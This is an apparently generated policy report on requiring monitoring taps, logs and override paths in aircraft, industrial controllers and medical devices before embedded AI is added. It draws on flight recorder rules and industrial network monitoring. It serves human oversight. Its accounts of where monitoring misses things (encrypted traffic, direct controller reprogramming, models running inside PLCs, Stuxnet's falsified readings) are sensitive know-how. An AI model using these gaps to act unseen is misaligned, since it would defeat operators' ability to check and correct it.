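# Requiring Monitoring, Logging and Override Interfaces in Long-Lived Systems Before AI Is Fitted

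## Long-lived platforms and the three kinds of oversight interface

Aircraft, industrial plants and hospital equipment often stay in service for decades, and in that time their owners replace the software more than once but keep the airframe, pipework or pump casing. A *platform* is a physical system of this kind, whose hardware outlasts several generations of its software. Manufacturers and owners are now adding *embedded AI* to platforms. Embedded AI is a learned model that runs in the platform or connects to it, and that advises on or controls what the platform physically does. A learned model's behaviour comes from training on data, whereas older control software follows rules an engineer wrote. The designers of many platforms did not plan for such a model.

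An *oversight interface* is a built-in means of monitoring a platform's automation, recording what it does, or taking control from it. These interfaces need hardware as well as software. An engineer can add a log to a web service by changing only the software, but adding one to an aircraft may require a mechanic to open panels and find room for a recorder, and someone then has to show that the aircraft is still safe to fly. The timing of the work therefore matters, and the people who write purchase contracts and safety rules have to decide whether to require the interfaces early, before anyone knows which AI will be fitted.

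### Why the hardware outlasts the software

The B-52 bomber has had an unusually long service life. According to *B-52 Bomber* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the first aircraft entered service in 1955 with a projected life of 20 years. Boeing delivered the last of the 744 aircraft in 1962, and the US Air Force plans to fly the 76 that remain into the 2050s. In 2050 the youngest airframe will be 88 years old. Thirteen programmes, estimated to cost about $21 billion in total, are changing the engines, radar, radios and many other systems while keeping the airframes. Because the programmes overlap, the Air Force may have to maintain as many as 31 different configurations between 2024 and 2036, so anyone adding equipment to the B-52 may have to fit it to several different versions of the aircraft.

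Industrial controllers have shorter lives. They are a form of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes, as in power, water and manufacturing. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), OT components usually last 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for ordinary information technology, and a whole OT system can last more than 20.

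Siemens announced in *Rozpoczęcie fazy wycofywania systemów z rodziny SIMATIC S7-300/ET200M z oferty handlowej* (2023), a letter to Polish customers, that it was withdrawing the SIMATIC S7-300, a widely sold family of controllers. The phase-out began on 1 October 2023, sales of new units continued for two more years, and spare parts or repairs are available until 1 October 2033. A plant that bought a controller in the last week of sales can count on eight years of factory support, although Siemens had already advised customers to plan a move to a newer product.

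The range is wider for medical devices. Their hardware often remains in use for 10 to 30 years, while the manufacturer may specify a software life cycle as short as a couple of months, according to the FBI's *Unpatched and Outdated Medical Devices Provide Cyber Attack Opportunities* (2022), a security notice to hospitals and manufacturers. The notice cites no survey for these figures and groups all medical devices together, from pumps to pacemakers, so they are better read as a rule of thumb than as a measurement of any one type.

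Hardware stays in service partly because a valve or a wing that worked last year will do the same job this year, and partly because changing anything is disruptive. NIST notes that both the vendor and the user of an industrial control application need to test an update thoroughly before installing it, that owners must schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and that the system may need to be revalidated afterwards. Operators respond by designing for stability. *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (2025), a paper on adding functions to industrial controllers already in use, describes systems that operators intend to leave largely unchanged for years or even decades, even though competitors and new regulations push them to make changes. Software ages without wearing out, because vendors stop issuing patches while attackers keep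 finding flaws.

NIST warns that many older operational technology (OT) systems have no error logging, and that their components may lack the computing resources to run current security functions. In some cases, it is not possible to add resources or features. NIST was writing about cybersecurity, but a log of an AI's actions would use the same scarce memory and processor time.

### One signal, from sensor to valve

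The three kinds of interface are easiest to tell apart on a single control loop. Take a tank in a chemical plant that steam keeps hot:

temperature sensor → controller → steam valve → tank → back to the sensor

The operator has set a target temperature of 80 °C for the tank, called the *set point*. The sensor measures 76 °C and sends the reading to the controller, which compares it with the set point and sends a command to open the steam valve to 60% to add heat. A motor on the valve, the *actuator*, opens it. The tank warms, the sensor sends a new reading, and the loop repeats. People watch the process on an operator's display, where they can also change the set point. A database called a historian stores the readings.

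The controller in such a plant is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that works in a repeating scan. *PLC-BinX* (2026), a study of PLC software, describes how the controller reads its inputs, runs the control program and then writes its outputs to the equipment in each scan. According to NIST, loops in OT repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

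*Monitoring* means watching the automation while it runs. It uses a monitoring tap, a connection that copies signals out of the platform but cannot change them. An engineer can place one tap on the wire from the sensor, where it picks up the 76 °C whether or not the controller has read the value correctly, and another on the wire to the valve, where it picks up the 60% command. A tap can also go on the data bus, the shared wiring and message format through which the platform's components exchange data. There it can cover many devices at once, but only the messages they send. None of these taps shows whether the valve moved, because the command still reads 60% if the motor has jammed. Detecting a jam requires a position sensor on the valve, with a wire already run to it.

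*Logging* means keeping a time-stamped record of inputs, outputs, commands and software versions for later use. An entry in an event log might show that at 14:03:07 the sensor read 76, the set point was 80, the command was 60%, and version 4.2 of the control program was running. A tap can supply the signals, but the log also needs storage, a trustworthy clock and some way to identify which software was in charge. If the controller scans ten times a second and the log takes one sample a second, the log misses nine out of ten outputs. If the display's clock runs two seconds ahead of the controller's, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the operator changed the set point before or after the valve opened.

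*Override* is a path by which a person or an independent device can block, replace or end an automated command. It can attach at the set point, at the controller or on the wire to the valve. A stop button that only sends a message to the controller is no use if the controller has frozen, whereas a switch on the output wire, downstream of the controller, still works. When the automation (here, the AI) is disconnected, a fallback controller has to take over and decide where the valve should be. This can be a simpler, trusted controller or a manual mode. For the tank, shutting off the steam may be enough, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent, so it needs a fallback that can keep flying it.

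An override also carries the risk that an intruder could use it to change the process, since that is what it is designed to do. A true tap doesn't carry this risk because it only lets signals out.

### AI that advises and AI that commands

Now add a learned model to the tank. In the mildest arrangement the model studies past batches and suggests that the operator raise the set point to 82 °C, and the operator agrees or doesn't. At the other end the model computes the valve position itself and sends it, many times a minute, with nobody in between. The software that has flown a modified F-16 fighter in US tests is of this second, commanding kind. Joint government guidance from nine agencies, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), draws much the same line between passive and active AI. (CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure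 Security Agency.)

*From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026) describes AI in today's industrial plants as mainly supporting decisions or adding to existing control, with the conventional controller still at the core of the system.

Some uses fall between the two. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026), a proposal for building control systems around AI agents, separates AI that computes or adapts control actions from AI that supplies information to the control system, such as the result of a visual inspection or an estimate of the process state. If a model estimates the temperature at the centre of the tank, where no sensor reaches, and the ordinary control program takes that estimate as its input, a bad estimate opens the valve just as a bad command would, and no person has had a chance to decline it. For oversight, such a model belongs with AI that commands.

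What each interface has to do depends on whether the model advises or commands. With an advising model, the operator is already the override, and the log mostly needs to record each suggestion and the operator's response. With a commanding model, the override must act as fast as the control loop or at least leave the process in a safe state, and the log must capture commands that no human saw. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* envisages agents that would also revise the control logic itself, with the changed parts validated again before use. A log of their actions would be close to worthless without the software version, since the same reading could lead to different commands before and after a revision.

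Many AI products can keep their own logs, which are useful because only the product has access to the inside of the model, such as its confidence in an answer or the options it ranked second and third. But these logs cover only the model's side of the connection. If the log shows a command of 40% and the valve went to 60%, the fault could be in the model's software, the link, the controller or the valve. A tap on the wire to the valve would rule out some of these. A separate log is also useful because a failure that corrupts the model's output may corrupt the product's log too. An owner who changed AI supplier every four years would use five products over the life of a 20-year plant, each with a different log format and different rules for what to record. The platform's interface would be the only one common to all five.

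### New units, old units and spare wire

In equipment rules, a *forward fit* requirement applies only to newly built units. *Retrofit* means adding equipment or software to units already in service. *Grandfathering* means exempting systems from a new rule because they were already built or sold, which every pure forward-fit rule does.

Forward fit is easy on owners but slow to take effect. If the machines in a fleet last 30 years and owners replace them at an even pace, only a third of the fleet complies ten years after the rule begins. On some platforms it has no effect. The last B-52 was built in 1962, so a forward-fit rule adopted since then would never have covered any aircraft. The Air Force is retrofitting a crash-survivable recorder to the B-52 fleet, at an estimated cost of $44.8 million, or around $590,000 per aircraft. GAO found that 17 of the 76 aircraft had one by August 2025.

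A *provision* is a middle course between fitting equipment now and fitting it later. The builder sets aside space or installs wiring, connectors, power or computing capacity now so that someone can add the equipment later. Leaving out provisions is expensive. Siemens Energy's *PCS7 I/O upgrade* (2026), a guide to replacing the modules that connect S7-era controllers to their field wiring, tells planners to confirm that the cabinet offers at least 264 mm of height. If the existing layout can't be changed, the new modules go on spacers above the cable ducts, and planners must check beforehand that each wire has enough spare length to reach them. Slack that an electrician left in the duct years earlier can make rewiring unnecessary. The B-52 lacks spare space in at least one place, so the Air Force has to remove a radio to make room for parts of the new radar.

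A provision is also a risk, because the builder pays for a connector that may never be used or may turn out to carry the wrong signals.

### Three answers to one question

The policy question is when, if ever, a duty to fit oversight interfaces should begin. There are three main answers.

A regulator or a large buyer can require these interfaces when the platform is built. The wiring can then go in while the panels are still open, but whoever sets the requirement has to guess which signals a future AI will make important. US defence law already has a similar requirement. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025), weapon programmes must, to the maximum extent practicable, follow a modular open systems approach (MOSA), which means designing from replaceable modules with standard interfaces. MOSA is meant to make upgrades cheaper, and a standard interface does not by itself provide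 logging or an override.

The duty can instead begin when someone installs AI. The requirement can then suit the actual model, but the interfaces have to be retrofitted, which is hard on a controller with no spare memory. Such a rule also needs a workable definition of installing AI, which is hard to write because, as CISA points out, some OT devices now arrive with AI built in.

Governments can instead leave the matter to buyers. Airlines, utilities and hospitals know their own machines and can write into a contract any terms the supplier will accept. CISA's voluntary guidance takes this approach, urging owners to log the inputs and outputs of their AI components and to demand openness from vendors. But passengers and patients, who bear much of the risk, have no say in the contract.

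A rule can also combine these approaches, for example by requiring space and wiring at the factory but the recorder itself only once AI is fitted. The choice among these options depends heavily on how much more retrofitting costs than factory installation, which aviation regulators have had to calculate for flight recorders.

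## Aircraft recorders: adding data channels to aircraft already built

Flight recorders are an unusually well-documented case of regulators requiring an oversight interface on machines already in service. In the United States, two agencies have argued over the price for decades. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can only recommend changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules and has to weigh their benefits against their costs. It does this in public, and airlines and manufacturers submit their own estimates, so public records show what a new data channel costs on a finished aircraft and on one not yet built.

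### How a measurement reaches the recorder

A flight data recorder continuously stores measurements, called *parameters*, such as airspeed and rudder position. (A separate device, the cockpit voice recorder, stores sound.) For each parameter, a sensor turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. The flight data acquisition unit gathers the signals, converts them to digital form and sends them to the recorder in a set order. The recorder is mostly memory, in a case built to survive impact and fire. In the terms used for the heated tank, the sensors and the acquisition unit form a monitoring tap, and the recorder holds the event log.

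Engineers measure a recorder's capacity in words per second, where each word holds one value. On a 64-word-per-second recorder, a parameter recorded four times a second uses four of the 64 words. Once all the words are in use, the airline can add a parameter only by removing an old one or buying a recorder with more capacity.

The route a signal takes from the sensor to the acquisition unit depends largely on the aircraft's age. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), a letter asking the FAA for better recorders, divides the airline fleet into two groups. On analogue aircraft each sensor has its own wire, and some of these aircraft have no acquisition unit, so the recorder converts the signals itself. Newer aircraft have a digital data bus that already carries readings from many sensors to the flight computers and cockpit displays, and the recorder can copy them. To record the rudder's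 position on an analogue aircraft, a mechanic has to fit a sensor in the tail and run a wire forward from it. On an aircraft with a bus, the reading may already be available, and the job is then mostly reprogramming.

The earliest recorders used metal foil, held about six parameters and were unreliable. An FAA docket containing *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; New Task* (1995) and the agency's 1996 proposal for new recorder rules reports that in accident and incident files from January 1983 to February 1986, 37 recorders, or 48%, had at least one parameter that had failed before the event. It also states that before better recorders arrived, people attributed many accidents to pilot error because they could identify no other cause. Anyone who supervises an AI that keeps no log could be blamed for the same reason.

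In 1987 the FAA gave airlines seven years, until May 1994, to replace the old recorders on their older aircraft with digital ones holding 11 parameters. The airlines objected that a separate noise law would soon push many of these aircraft into retirement, and that a new recorder was wasted on an aircraft with a few years left. The FAA turned down their first request for relief in 1991, but in 1993 it let some of the noisier aircraft stay at six parameters until they retired or until the end of 1998, whichever came first. The FAA's *Extension of Compliance Date for Installation of Digital Flight Data Recorders* (1994) then extended the deadline for the others to their next heavy maintenance check, but no later than 26 May 1995.

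### Two accidents and the wrong channels

On 3 March 1991 United Airlines flight 585, a Boeing 737, was turning towards the runway at Colorado Springs when it rolled rapidly to the right, pitched nose down and hit the ground almost vertically. All 25 people on board died. On 8 September 1994 USAir flight 427, also a 737, rolled to the left on its approach to Pittsburgh and crashed in much the same way, killing 132. Investigators needed to know whether a control surface such as the rudder had moved abnormally and, if so, whether the pilots, the autopilot or a fault had moved it.

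Both aircraft carried flight data recorders. United's recorded five parameters: altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and the moments when a pilot keyed the microphone. The rules required no more on a 737 of that age. USAir had retrofitted six more parameters ahead of the 1995 deadline, but these left out data that investigators needed. According to the NTSB, they did not cover the positions of the cockpit controls or control surfaces, sideways acceleration or the state of the autopilot. The Board finished its report on the Colorado Springs accident without finding a probable cause, and in February 1995 it still had none for the second crash.

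Fuller records helped investigators in two other accidents in 1994. An ATR 72 turboprop with 98 recorded parameters crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people aboard. Within hours of receiving the recorder, the Board's laboratory could see that the autopilot had disengaged as the wing's angle to the airflow reached 5 degrees, and that within a quarter of a second the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft, had swung almost to their limit. The Board issued urgent safety recommendations within days. The other aircraft, a Saab 340B, lost both engines over Louisiana and made a forced landing. Its recorder held 128 parameters, including the positions of the power levers, which showed that the crew had pulled the levers into a range that the flight manual forbids in the air. Investigators could then set aside mechanical failure of the propellers, which had been plausible because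 similar propellers had failed before.

The 737s had the wrong channels because regulators had chosen parameters by studying past accidents. For decades, those had mostly involved wind shear, runway overruns and serviceable aircraft flown into the ground. Airspeed and altitude explain much about such accidents. Loss of control was rarer, so the rules neglected data on the controls. A regulator choosing channels for an AI that nobody has built is in a worse position, because there are no past accidents to study.

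The older rules also let operators record either the pilot's input or the resulting movement of the control surface, provided that one could be worked out from the other. In the 737 investigations, the NTSB found that this was not always possible, because in some failures the surface could move independently of the cockpit control. The jammed valve on the heated tank posed the same problem. The Board asked for both the input and the surface movement to be recorded. It also added a note to its parameter list that each aircraft type would need to be assessed for novel or unique features and given dedicated parameters to suit them. Such a clause could cover an AI function without naming it in advance.

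### What the 1997 rule required

The NTSB asked the FAA to have every airline 737 record control inputs, control surface positions and sideways acceleration by the end of 1995, ten months away, and to have most other airliners upgraded by January 1998. The FAA instead set up a working group with airlines, manufacturers and pilots. When the group failed to agree after several months of meetings, the FAA wrote the rule itself.

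The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) set different requirements for new and existing aircraft. New aircraft had to record 57 parameters starting three years after the rule took effect, and 88 starting five years after, in August 2002. The first 57 matched the European list, and the other 31 came from the NTSB's recommendations. Existing aircraft had to be upgraded within four years, and the number of parameters they had to record depended on their age and the equipment they already had. The FAA said it drew these categories so that owners would not have to replace whole systems for small gains.

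Several companies thought even this was too much. Fairchild, which built 19-seat aircraft, pointed out that aircraft of that size had no history of unexplained accidents, and argued that a recorder would take money away from things that did make flying safer. The FAA conceded that recorders do not prevent accidents by themselves and that the benefit might not show immediately. But it answered that nobody knew why the two 737s had crashed, so nobody could say that the cause was confined to 737s. That is a fair reply for large jets with similar control systems, but a weaker one for small turboprops, where the FAA relied mainly on its policy of holding all scheduled airlines to one level of safety.

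Airbus proposed calculating some of the missing parameters from others already recorded, and a team at West Virginia University offered a "virtual" recorder that it said would do the same job far more cheaply. The NTSB wanted direct measurement, arguing that a derived figure depends on too many other variables to settle the cause of an accident, and the FAA agreed. The same objection would apply to inferring an AI's commands from the aircraft's subsequent movement.

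### What a channel cost, with and without an acquisition unit

The NTSB's 1995 letter breaks the cost of a retrofit into its parts. Engineering and the design of a kit came to about $250,000 for each aircraft type, or $500 per aircraft if 500 of them were flying. A manufacturer of acquisition units estimated about $1,000 for each added parameter, of which the sensor accounted for only $200 to $400. The other 60% to 80% went on wiring and labour. An aircraft without an acquisition unit might need one for a further $15,000 to $20,000. Putting the estimates together, the Board thought that bringing an analogue aircraft up to its proposed list of 24 items would cost between $25,000 and $70,000. (US consumer prices have roughly doubled since then.)

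Aircraft whose recording systems had spare capacity were much cheaper to upgrade. On most 737s, the existing recorder and acquisition unit could take the few control parameters the NTSB wanted most urgently, and the NTSB estimated that adding them would cost $10,000 to $20,000 per aircraft. It gave no figure for bringing aircraft with a digital bus up to the full list of parameters, but expected this to cost less than on analogue aircraft because most of the rewiring would stay inside the electronics compartment. For aircraft not yet built, it said the cost would usually be "minimal if the parameters are specified before the airplane is built".

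The Board also calculated the cost per passenger. A 150-seat aircraft that makes three flights a day, 65% full, carries just over a million people in ten years, so even a $70,000 retrofit costs less than seven cents per passenger. But airlines paid the whole cost at once, and for an aircraft with three years left to fly, it would have been spread over far fewer passengers. The NTSB allowed for this by leaving out most of the aircraft that were about to be retired under the noise law.

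When the FAA proposed weaker recording requirements for older aircraft that had no acquisition unit, the NTSB argued that each of them should get one, at an additional $50,000 per aircraft. The unit would let the aircraft record everything on the Board's list and have spare capacity for whatever later accidents or new technology made necessary. In effect, the NTSB was asking for a provision. The FAA refused because it judged the cost of redesign and retrofit excessive for older and simpler aircraft. These aircraft therefore continued to record fewer parameters, which saved their owners the $50,000 but meant that investigators of any later accident would have less data.

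Aircraft that already had an acquisition unit could still be expensive to upgrade. ATR, the Franco-Italian manufacturer of the aircraft lost at Roselawn, told the FAA that its aircraft would need extra wiring and changes to the hardware and software of their acquisition units to record the flight controls and the master warning as the rule required. It estimated that parts and labour would cost US operators $100,000 per aircraft, not counting time out of service. ATR was asking for a more flexible rule, so it had no reason to keep its estimate low, but the figure was twice what the NTSB expected it to cost to fit a unit to an aircraft that had never had one. The FAA did not change the rule.

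Japan Airlines had filled nearly all the slots in its acquisition units with parameters for its own monitoring programme, and said that rearranging them would take several months and several million dollars. Airborne Express, an American cargo carrier, said that a recorder fitted to 70% of its fleet couldn't store sideways acceleration as often as the rule required. The recorder's manufacturer replied that it could, if the airline dropped a parameter that the rules did not require and used the spare channels. Operators find uses for spare capacity, so a rule that reserves room for a future AI's log would have to require owners to keep that room empty, or at least to clear it at their own expense.

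### Four years, and then the exceptions

The four-year schedule was a compromise. The NTSB wanted two years and the pilots' union three, while Lufthansa and the US regional airlines asked for six. Manufacturers said they needed more than three years for the engineering alone. The FAA concluded that a two-year programme would be extremely expensive and perhaps impossible, because airlines would have to ground aircraft outside normal maintenance.

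Timing the work to coincide with heavy maintenance avoided much of that disruption. The FAA defined a heavy check as one that keeps the aircraft out of service for at least four days and gives mechanics access to its major structure. The panels are already off, so the extra cost of running a wire is mostly the wire and the labor. The rule told airlines to do the work at the first heavy check more than two years after it took effect, and no later than four years after. The agency feared that without the heavy-check requirement, airlines would wait until the last few months and then compete for the same parts and hangars. It rejected Southwest Airlines' request to keep only the four-year deadline.

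Some aircraft never had to comply. The de Havilland Twin Otter, a small aircraft popular for sightseeing flights, had no space designed for a flight data recorder. One operator told the FAA that nobody had ever fitted one to its model and that the manufacturer did not want to share the cost of certifying the change. The FAA granted an exemption. The FAA's *Digital Flight Data Recorder Requirements* (2003) lengthened the list of exceptions, which by then included the Convair 580, the Lockheed Hercules in civil use and several Fokker and Shorts models. The agency considered the age of each type, the number still flying and the expected cost of the upgrade. It said the cost would probably have forced some older models out of service. Most of these aircraft still had to maintain the recorders that earlier rules required, so they were in effect grandfathered at the older standard.

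The 1997 rule also caused trouble for much newer aircraft. It specified how finely and how often a recorder must measure each parameter, and some Airbus, Boeing and Dassault aircraft recorded the required parameters at slightly the wrong resolution. In one case, Boeing calculated the shortfall as 9/10,000 of an inch of movement at the trailing edge of an aileron. Correcting such differences would have produced no useful gain in data, and Boeing estimated that it would take up to three years and cost $38 million for 534 aircraft, or about $71,000 each. In August 2001, five days before the deadline, the FAA suspended the resolution requirements for the affected aircraft. It relaxed them permanently in 2003, and the NTSB accepted nearly all the changes. Airbus had pointed out the mismatch before the rule became final, but the FAA had not fully addressed its comment.

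By then Boeing had also changed the part under suspicion. In 1997 the FAA had cited the company's planned changes to the 737's rudder system as a reason not to rush the recorder programme, since both would draw on the same engineers and money. *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations for Boeing 737 Airplanes*, a later FAA proposal for extra rudder monitoring, had to cover a different set of aircraft from the one first planned, because the agency had meanwhile ordered significant changes to the rudder itself. Retrofitted monitoring can therefore arrive too late to catch the fault it was meant to detect, and the risk is presumably greater with software, which changes faster than a rudder.

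### The 2026 rule on voice recorders

The most recent US recorder rule covers cockpit sound. In July 2017 an Air Canada Airbus A320 lined up to land on a taxiway at San Francisco, descended to 100 feet and flew over waiting aircraft before climbing away. Its cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and had overwritten the crew's conversation by the time Air Canada officials learned how serious the event was. The NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders in 2018 and has since counted at least 14 more investigations hampered by overwritten recordings.

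The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), published on 2 February, requires 25-hour recorders only on newly built aircraft. It applies to airliners built from 16 May 2025, a date Congress had already set. The deadline for the lightest aircraft is February 2029. Pilots' unions objected on privacy grounds, but the FAA kept the rule.

The FAA found that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one, and sometimes hardly more. It expects manufacturers to build 30,363 affected aircraft over the next 20 years. At the maximum price difference, the extra cost would be about $151 million, or $69.7 million with future spending discounted at 7% a year. The agency estimated that retrofitting the 23,273 aircraft already flying would cost $582 million, based on a catalogue price of about $25,000 per recorder.

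The $25,000 figure for an existing aircraft is almost five times the $5,209 figure for a new one because the owner has to buy a second recorder, not because a finished aircraft is harder to work on. Neither figure includes labour. The buyer of a new aircraft needs a voice recorder anyway and pays only the difference in price between two models, whereas the owner of an existing aircraft has already paid for a two-hour recorder and must replace it. For the owner of an old analogue aircraft in 1997, by contrast, most of the money went on wiring that the aircraft had never had.

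The FAA gave two reasons for leaving existing aircraft out. First, the cost of retrofitting them needed further study, because a retrofit would add many aircraft and some might need more than a simple recorder swap. Second, Congress had already acted. A law of 16 May 2024 gives operators until May 2030 to put 25-hour recorders into airliners, broadly those in scheduled airline service or designed for 30 or more passengers. The law also provides that nothing in it should change the scope of the FAA's pending proposal or delay it, and the FAA took this as a reason not to add a retrofit of its own.

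The United States requires retrofits for some aircraft but not all. Of the 23,273 existing aircraft, 7,809 fly under the airline rules and are covered by the law. More than half are business and private aircraft, most of which the law probably doesn't cover. The FAA expects new aircraft to replace about 78% of today's fleet within 20 years. Around 5,000 of today's aircraft would still be flying, and those the law doesn't cover may never get the longer recording.

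The United States made 25-hour recorders more expensive for aircraft owners by waiting to require them. Europe has required them on large new aircraft since January 2021, but until May 2025 a large American aircraft built for domestic routes could still leave the factory with a two-hour recorder. If that aircraft is an airliner, its owner must replace the recorder by 2030 for roughly $25,000, when fitting a 25-hour recorder at the factory would have added at most about $5,000.

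### Disputed totals and missing costs

The NTSB and L3Harris, a manufacturer of flight recorders, both argued that the FAA had overstated the cost of a retrofit. L3Harris counted 8,243 aircraft that would need one, and the NTSB counted 13,500. At $25,000 each, those counts would lower the equipment cost to about $206 million or $338 million. The FAA replied that L3Harris had counted only commercial aircraft. The NTSB had left out cargo aircraft with no passenger seats and small aircraft with six to nine seats, some of which also need a voice recorder. The FAA's count seems more accurate, at least for a rule covering every aircraft that must carry a recorder. But Congress chose a narrower retrofit, and the lower figures suggest what one would cost.

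L3Harris also said that $25,000 was too high, because airlines negotiate and rarely pay the catalogue price. As a seller of recorders, it is well placed to know, but it would also gain from a rule requiring thousands of owners to buy them. The FAA said it had only public prices to work from. L3Harris also claimed, based on a Canadian analysis, that a retrofit would bring $191 million in benefits over ten years. The FAA did not accept this, because it could not predict future incidents or show that the recordings alone would lead to the improvements.

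The agency didn't put a money value on the benefits of its own rule either. It said the rule would roughly pay for itself if it prevented five deaths in 20 years, using the official US figure of $13.7 million per life. By the same arithmetic, replacing every existing recorder would have to prevent about 42 deaths to cover the cost of the equipment alone. Nobody knows how many deaths, if any, longer recordings would prevent. Any attempt to justify logs for AI will face the same uncertainty, because a log's benefits depend on changes that people make later.

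Several costs are missing from the totals. Gulfstream said that manufacturers might have to recertify aircraft designs with the new recorder, and the FAA agreed but had no data to estimate the cost. ATR said that operators would need new equipment to download the recordings. The FAA accepted that some would, but left this cost out too, partly because many operators were already buying the tools to meet other rules. The $582 million for existing aircraft is too low in that it excludes installation work and time out of service, and too high in that it includes aircraft that will retire before the new recorder is fitted.

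For many aircraft the missing labour may be small, because the recorder is a standard part. The aviation standards body ARINC publishes specifications for the wiring and design of such equipment, and a 25-hour recorder has similar dimensions and connections to the two-hour model. The FAA calls the new units "near drop-in replacements", and it agreed with the NTSB and L3Harris that operators of modern aircraft can exchange recorders during routine maintenance without much difficulty. Older aircraft may need extra parts and labour, but the FAA did not estimate how many aircraft would. The people who standardised the recorder's shape and connectors did not need to foresee 25-hour recordings. The first voice recorders, in the 1960s, held 30 minutes of sound, and capacity has since grown fiftyfold.

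A standard housing helps only when the signals already reach it. The 25-hour recorder uses the same cockpit microphones as its predecessor and stores more audio. The 1997 rule required measurements that many aircraft did not take, and a standard box could not make up for a missing sensor in the tail. A recorder for embedded AI could face either situation. If the AI's commands and software version already travel on the aircraft's data bus, an acquisition unit with free slots could record them after some reprogramming. If the AI sits in its own box with a private connection to the controls, someone will have to install new wiring, and in the 1995 estimates the wiring and labour cost more than the sensor.

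## Industrial control: monitoring equipment that was not built to keep records

An airliner carries a recorder that can store additional data if a regulator wants it, but few industrial plants have an equivalent. Their data is spread across several kinds of computer that engineers installed for other purposes, and the computer that directly controls the valves usually stores the least.

### Controllers, supervisory systems and historians

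Engineers often sort a plant's equipment into the levels of the Purdue model, which CISA and its partner agencies used in their December 2025 guidance on AI. Sensors and valves are at level 0, and controllers such as PLCs are at level 1. Level 2 holds the supervisory systems, often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collect readings from the controllers, show them to operators, raise alarms and send new set points to the controllers. The historian is at level 3 with other systems that serve the whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are the office networks.

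On the heated tank, the supervisory system reads the temperature from the controller about once a second, and the historian receives a copy. The historian misses anything that happens between readings. It also discards some of the readings it receives, because engineers usually save disk space by storing a value only when it has changed by more than a set amount. If that amount is 1 percentage point, successive valve commands of 60%, 60.4%, 59.7% and 60.3% leave a single entry of 60%. This makes sense when people use the archive to see slow trends, but if a learned model made many small corrections, the archive would record almost none of them.

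The controller typically keeps a short diagnostic list of faults, restarts and changes between running and stopped, and new entries overwrite the oldest. It does not record who sent a command. Designers of older controllers assumed that anyone able to send a command was already inside the plant, so they did not make the controller check who was sending it.

In Modbus, a protocol that dates from 1979 and is still common, a message to open the steam valve to 60% carries little more than the controller's address, a code for "write", a register number such as 12, and the value 600. It contains no password, user name, time or unit. The controller obeys whether the message came from the operator's display or from a stranger's laptop. Anyone reading the message later needs the plant's own list of registers to tell that 600 means 60.0% of valve travel, because register 12 might be a pump speed at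 another plant. Newer protocols such as OPC UA can attach names, units and times to values and check who is asking, but an old controller usually needs a separate gateway to use them. CISA warns that AI is harder to connect to older equipment that lacks standard data formats.

### Copying the traffic

The usual way to get better records from such a plant is passive monitoring, which means copying the messages that pass between the controllers without changing the controllers themselves.

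Suppose the tank's controller, the operator's display and the historian all plug into one network switch. A technician can put a hardware tap in the cable between the controller and the switch. The tap passes the signal along and sends a copy out of another port. The technician has to unplug the controller's network cable briefly to fit the tap, so the owner may wait for a planned outage.

The alternative is a mirror port. The technician sets the switch to copy all traffic through certain ports and send the copies to a spare one. Nobody has to unplug the controller, but the switch has to support mirroring, and the simple switches in many older plants don't. The switch can also drop copies when there is more traffic than the mirror port can carry. If the devices send 240 megabits a second and the mirror port carries 100, more than half the copies are lost. Control traffic is normally far lighter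 than this, although a few video cameras on the same switch could fill the port.

A monitoring computer receives the copies and decodes them, turning a string of bytes into "write 600 to register 12". Over some weeks, its software builds a baseline of which devices communicate with each other, with which commands and how often. It then raises an alert when it detects something outside that baseline, such as an unfamiliar laptop or a write command from a device that has only ever read. A person has to work out whether the cause is an attack, a fault or a contractor doing scheduled maintenance.

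Copying traffic at the network switch leaves several gaps. The controller's command to the valve often travels as an electric current on a separate wire that bypasses the switch, so the copied traffic contains only the controller's report of what it sent. Older serial cables also bypass the switch. An engineer who plugs a laptop directly into the controller's programming socket can rewrite the control program without sending anything over the network. If the engineer loads the program over the network instead, the monitoring computer can detect the download, but it cannot follow what the new program does on each scan.

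The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, exploited this last gap. It altered controllers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant so that operators saw normal readings while centrifuges ran at damaging speeds. A network tap above those controllers would have copied the false readings, but a tap on the wires to the machines could have exposed the discrepancy.

Software can also retrieve a controller's program from time to time and compare it with a trusted copy. This can reveal some changes that passive monitoring misses, but it requires sending requests to the controller, which take up some of its time. Encrypting messages protects them from intruders, but it also means the monitoring computer can detect only that two devices exchanged something.

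How much a tap would reveal about an AI therefore depends on where the AI runs. CISA reports that some modern PLCs already run small pre-trained models for jobs such as balancing loads or holding a known safe state. Such a model can read its inputs and set an output without sending any network message. A model on a separate server is much easier to monitor because its commands must cross the network to reach the controller.

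### The monitoring rule for the North American grid

The electric power industry is now making passive monitoring compulsory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the power grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and enforces them. The older cybersecurity standards focused mainly on the perimeter of a utility's control network, so an intruder who got past it, or a supplier with legitimate access, could move around inside unobserved. In January 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write a standard for monitoring activity inside the network, and FERC approved that standard in June 2025 (*Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1*, 2025).

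Under NERC's *CIP-015-1*, a utility must collect data feeds from its internal networks and have methods for detecting and evaluating anomalous activity. It chooses the feeds but must document a risk-based reason for its choice. It must protect the data against unauthorised deletion or change. It must also keep the data on each anomaly at least until it has finished dealing with that anomaly, but may discard the rest.

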